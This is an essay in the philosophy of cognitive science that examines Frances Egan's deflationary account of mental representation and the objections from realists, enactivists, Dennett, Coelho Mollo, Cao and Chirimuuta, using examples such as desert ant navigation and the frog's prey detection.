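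To apply the dilemma to Egan, suppose a neuroscientist explains how someone picks up a cup by saying that the brain represents where the cup is. Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *Why Bother With Mental Representations?*, see Ramsey's objection here as an instance of the general argument from a theory's success to the reality of what it posits. Egan seems to have three options:

- Content helps to explain the reach. She then has the usual reason to believe in it, and she is a realist.
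- Content does not help, and scientists will eventually stop mentioning it. She is then an eliminativist.
- Content does not help, but scientists will go on mentioning it as a commentary on their theories. She then has to show that this is how they use it.

Egan chooses the last option, so her view depends heavily on scientific practice. William Bechtel argued in 2016 that she gets the practice wrong. After the discovery of place cells, researchers found other cells that respond to the direction of a rat's head or to the boundaries of its surroundings, and Bechtel thinks the goal of this work was to determine what the cells represent. Egan replies that the achievement was to find out which conditions each kind of cell responds to and how it affects behaviour. Coelho Mollo thinks scientists seldom worry enough about the status of concepts like representation for us to tell which view they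 would endorse. That seems right about place cells. The experiments were worth doing on either description, so the practice does not support Egan's view over Bechtel's.

Bayesian models of perception are harder for Egan's view to accommodate. Michael Rescorla points out that these models classify perceptual states as estimates of particular shapes in the world. For example, a model might explain why a shaded disc looks like a bump by positing that the visual system assumes light comes from above, and so estimates that the surface curves outwards. Egan answers that most such models do not yet specify any inner structures or processes that could serve as vehicles for content. She argues that a theory without vehicles is not committed to representations, whatever words it uses.

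This is awkward to say about a theory that consists largely of claims about what the visual system estimates. Egan can describe the rest of it as a mathematical function, given by Bayes' theorem, and treat the talk of shapes as a placeholder until someone finds the mechanism. She may turn out to be right, but at present her account describes this part of psychology less naturally than Rescorla's does.

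Coelho Mollo also considers Neander's charge that Egan's view is a form of eliminativism. The charge would hold if scientists needed the gloss only because their theories were immature, since the gloss would then disappear as they learned more. Coelho Mollo answers that scientists will always need the gloss to connect computations with the successes they set out to explain.

So Egan and the eliminativist predict different things about what scientists will say, but it is less clear that they disagree about what is in the brain.

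### The complaint from the other side

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that basic minds have no content, use this agreement against Egan in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*. Their complaint runs roughly as follows:

1. The main reason for positing representations, and not just inner causes, is that what they are about helps to explain cognition.
2. Deflationists deny that content explains anything.
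3. So deflationists have given up the main reason for positing representations.

Hutto and Myin conclude that the arguments for deflationism, if they are good, support the enactivists' long-held view that some cognition has no content. Buchanan and Grzankowski observe that a realist can read this as a warning against deflationism, while an opponent of representation can treat Egan as an ally who has taken the first step toward their view.

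The homing of desert ants helps to show how much of the original reason survives. Buchanan and Grzankowski take the example from Albert Newen and Gottfried Vosgerau, who use it to argue that some behaviour is too flexible to explain by stimulus and response. As an ant looks for food, it keeps a running total of its distance and direction from the nest. Suppose it is 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the nest when it finds something to eat. Its stored "home vector" is then (−30, −40), which would take it straight back. If a gust of wind first carries it 10 metres further east, and it does not register the change, it will walk to

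(40, 40) + (−30, −40) = (10, 0).

It is now 10 metres east of the nest, where it starts to search in loops.

Nothing at that spot looks or smells like the nest, so we have to mention something inside the ant to explain why it stopped there. This is a good reason to posit a vehicle, and it does not depend on what the vehicle is about. A state with a certain value controlled how far the ant walked and in which direction. So if "representations" means the inner states Egan is a realist about, she can reject the first premise.

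Hutto and Myin can reply that Egan has justified positing an inner state but not calling it a representation. She holds that a state functions as a representation if a theory of some cognitive capacity identifies it as a vehicle and a gloss assigns it content. Without that assignment, she says, it would be a "mere causal relay". But the gloss changes nothing in the ant, so whether the ant's state is a relay or a representation depends on what theorists do.

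The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, shows why this is odd. It has weighted arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close a steam valve, which slows the engine down. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Egan declines to answer because her account concerns only theories of cognitive capacities, so she doesn't have to find representations everywhere. But if neurons regulated an animal's movements in the same way, they could count as representations on her account because of the kind of capacity they served.

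Egan answers more generally that a successful reduction often seems to make its subject disappear. Biochemists explain life by molecular processes, and believers in a vital force might have complained that this left out life itself. In the same way, a theory that really explains how we represent things will at some point stop mentioning representation, and what is left may look like a chain of causes. Ramsey treats this as a reason to reject a theory, but Egan sees it as a sign of progress, provided that a gloss connects the theory with what we wanted to explain.

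The comparison with life does not fully support Egan, because biologists still think that frogs are literally alive, and would be even if there were no biologists. If content were like life, the reduction would explain what content is, and realism would be true. Egan denies that this is so for content. In a passage of her book that Chirimuuta quotes, she says that the computational theory explains how an animal's activity is directed at parts of its surroundings, and that this "directedness" has no correctness conditions. On her view, only the theory and the gloss together give "full-blooded representation". Hutto and Myin could accept much of that, but they would disagree with Egan about how much of cognition consists of inner computation and about whether a gloss is worth adding.

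### Why realism might stop at the vehicles

Mace and Roskies predict that Egan's view will collapse. Egan replies that vehicle realism and content pragmatism are "independently motivated". In her view, the causal roles of vehicles support the realism, and the part that theorists' aims play in ascribing content supports the pragmatism.

Realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content seem to be independent, since philosophers accept each without the other. Shea believes in vehicles but rejects pragmatism about content, and Michael Kirchhoff rejects realism about both. The two views could still conflict, because the reasons for pragmatism about content may apply equally to vehicles. It can be just as unclear which neural activity to group together.

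Coelho Mollo puts the challenge in a general form: if scientists will never be able to do without content in their explanations, why should we believe in computational mechanisms but not in content? Coelho Mollo answers that computation fits into a scientific picture of the world better than content does. Forty years of work have not produced an agreed account of content, while recent accounts of physical computation look much more promising. It is therefore reasonable to include computation in the theory and leave content out.

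This is a principled place to draw the line, but it might not be permanent. Coelho Mollo accepts that pragmatism would lose most of its motivation if somebody naturalised content, and that its prospects depend on whether computation proves easier to naturalise than content. Egan would still want a gloss in that case. She suggests that the natural conditions for content would probably be very complicated and that mindless things might satisfy them, so we would need a gloss to connect these conditions with thoughts as we know them. Some philosophers think, for example, that plants' internal clocks represent the time of day. But a realist can use a gloss too, so the need for one would not be a reason to remain a pragmatist.

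A commenter on Egan's précis argues that the theory must also have pragmatic elements. Describing something in a frog as a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, since one could describe the same processes chemically. Egan replies that describing the target in terms of content does not make the explanation depend on content. This reply is good but incomplete. People study faults in the earth's crust because they care about earthquakes, but the faults do not depend on anyone's caring. People's interests can therefore determine what they study without helping to make their conclusions true. Egan's view requires that interests only determine which vehicles we study, but that they help make attributions of content true.

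The 2025 *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* finds a different instability, in how Egan sorts mental states into types. If she sorts them by what is inside the head, she is an internalist. If she sorts them partly by the environment, the environment is essential to them, which threatens her deflationism. According to the review, she seems to want neither of these outcomes.

For computational states she clearly chooses the first, since she counts Visua and Twin Visua as the same type of mechanism. The difficulty is with experiences, which she sorts by the objects that normally cause them. If this is only a way of picking experiences out, she still has to explain what makes two of them the same.

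### Other ways of standing in the middle

Egan's is not the only view between full realism about content and its denial. The alternatives differ in what they count as real:

| Position | What is real | Which of Egan's commitments it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dennett's real patterns | Patterns in behaviour that we can predict by ascribing beliefs | That representation requires vehicles inside the system |
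| Coelho Mollo's deflationary realism | Representations, approximately as an idealised model describes them | That content belongs only to a gloss |
| Rosa Cao's account of representations by their use | The uses that make something a representation | That vehicles are real independently of our purposes |
| Mazviita Chirimuuta's view in *The Brain Abstracted* | The brain's causal network and its relations to the world | That researchers can be straightforward realists about vehicles |

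In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposes that a pattern exists in some data if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing them all. Suppose a string of 1,000 digits alternates between 0 and 1 except in two places. "Alternate 0 and 1, with exceptions at 17 and 60" is much shorter than the string, and it would be a good description even if nobody had noticed the pattern. Similarly, we can predict a great deal about people by ascribing beliefs to them, without tracking their neurons. For Dennett, these ascriptions are true because the pattern exists, regardless of what is in the head.

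Dropping vehicles in this way makes it easier to treat ascriptions of belief as true. Coelho Mollo suggests that a pragmatist about neural content could adopt Dennett's account of belief, and reports that Egan seemed attracted to something like it in a 2015 exchange with Neander. The drawback is that we can't infer how an animal's brain works from a pattern in its behaviour. Two animals could behave alike because of very different mechanisms, and someone who records from V1 wants to know which mechanism is there. The view also doesn't remove indeterminacy. One person may describe a string by a simple rule with many exceptions, and another by a complicated rule with few. If "it is after flies" and "it is after small dark moving things" both summarise a frog's behaviour well, both patterns are real, and we still don't know whether snapping at a BB was a mistake.

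Coelho Mollo, who defended the coherence of Egan's position in 2017, later moved towards realism. *Deflationary Realism* (Coelho Mollo 2020) argues that scientists extend a model first used for public representations, such as maps, to cognitive systems because they want to explain the same kind of thing in both cases. The model is idealised, so it does not match the brain in every respect. On this view, puzzles about exactly what a representation represents arise when philosophers expect too close a match. Coelho Mollo's *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* compares representations to genes and species, which philosophers of science also try to understand better while the science continues.

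This position challenges Egan because it resembles her own defence of computation. She says that brains compute approximately, and that idealisation is compatible with realism. Coelho Mollo can likewise say that brains represent approximately. Egan's best reply is that a system can only approximate something definite. A noisy adder approximates addition, and we can measure its error. But the frog's R fits several contents that disagree about BBs, and calling each of them an idealisation doesn't tell us which one the frog approximates. Deflationary realism therefore has to say which features of public representations carry over to the brain. If determinate accuracy conditions are not among them, a realist like Neander will think that too little has carried over.

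Mace and Roskies classify Cao's 2022 paper *Putting Representations to Use* and Chirimuuta's book as pragmatist about vehicles as well as content. Starting from use is attractive when two brain areas respond to different aspects of the same burst of firing, since each aspect can be a vehicle for one use. Egan could accept this if the uses are causal facts about the two areas, but not if they include scientists' uses, because vehicles would then depend on our purposes, as she thinks content does.

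In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta uses a comparison from biology to show how talk of representation simplifies accounts of the brain. Ernst Mayr distinguished two explanations of why a warbler starts its migration on a certain day. One involves immediate triggers such as hormones, and the other skips them and appeals to what made migration worthwhile, such as food at the destination. Describing a V1 cell as representing an edge similarly lets researchers skip the steps between the edge and the firing. Chirimuuta leaves open whether representations exist, so on this view scientists can use the notion for their own purposes without waiting for philosophers to find natural relations that fix content.

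If Egan gave up realism about vehicles, she would no longer have to say which activity forms a single vehicle, but she would lose the comparison with genes, and with it her usual reason for denying that she is a fictionalist. Staying neutral is also hard. Coelho Mollo objects that if representations are as fruitful as Chirimuuta believes, we have good reason to be cautious realists about them. In reply, Chirimuuta rejects the project of naturalising content but is sympathetic to treating representational relations as basic or emergent, and adds, "At heart, I am a realist!" That brings the view close to primitivism, so it can move towards realism, as Egan's can.

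### The line between deflationism and fictionalism

Egan's appeal to the causal powers of vehicles does not separate her from a fictionalist who believes in the vehicles and treats only their content as made up. Any remaining difference has to concern whether sentences that ascribe content are true.

A fictionalist says that the sentence "The frog's brain mistook the BB for a fly" is untrue but correct within a useful story, as it is correct within Arthur Conan Doyle's stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. Egan says in her précis that neural states have accuracy conditions "only relative to" a gloss, and one could read this the same way, with the gloss as the story. But something can be relative without being fictional. A train that arrives at 12.05 is late by a timetable that says 12.00 and on time by one that says 12.05. Although people write timetables for their own convenience,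 it is true that the train is late if the 12.00 timetable is in force, and nobody has to pretend anything to say so.

If a gloss works like a timetable, Egan has a position of her own. Theorists choose a gloss to serve their purposes, as a railway company chooses a timetable, but once they have chosen one on which R means "fly", it is literally true that R was in error when the BB set it off. The publicity for a podcast about Egan's book, however, describes her as holding that glosses "should not be taken literally". That would make them more like stories, and her position would not be distinct from the fictionalist's. Her own claim about accuracy conditions fits either reading.

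The timetable reading has a problem, however. "Late" means only "after the scheduled time", and everyone knows that people set the schedule, but "mistook" seems to mean more than "departed from a standard that scientists chose". Realists, at least, mean that the frog's brain got something wrong for the frog. If neuroscientists mean this too, what they say is untrue on Egan's view, and she is a fictionalist about it after all. If they mean only that a cell fired without its normal cause, she can call it true. Many scientists in Favela and Machery's survey were reluctant to say that a brain area had misrepresented a house, but this doesn't show which of these meanings they have in mind.

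The middle position also risks ending up too close to realism. Neander allowed that R might have one content relative to one method of explanation and another relative to a second. Suppose that the aim of explaining the frog's place in its environment, together with the facts about frogs, always makes "fly" the best content for R. Then "R means 'fly' for the purposes of ecology" would be true even if nobody had ever taken up ecology. That would be realism about relative content, much like Neander's. Egan can avoid this by saying that a theorist's aims seldom fully settle which content is best, because that also depends on the words available and on what readers already know, as it did for the author who tried "edgedow" on two planets.

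*Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* has planned a symposium on Egan's book that may take up this question. *CfP for a Symposium on Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Aizawa 2025) lists Drayson, Martínez, Grzankowski and Sprevak among the invited commentators. Anyone who treats the gloss as a kind of story would have to answer Sprevak's objections to fictionalism. The call gave the last quarter of 2026 as the expected date, and no commentaries seem to have appeared by early December.

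The views differ most clearly over cases that predate any theorist. Suppose a frog snapped at a rolling pebble ten million years ago. A realist thinks there was a fact at the time about whether the frog's brain was in error, even if we cannot now say what it was. A fictionalist thinks there was no error, though we may talk as if there had been. On the timetable reading, Egan can apply a present-day gloss to the ancient frog, just as we can give that day's temperature in Celsius. The frog's brain was in error on one gloss but not on another, and nothing about the frog makes either gloss the right one to use.
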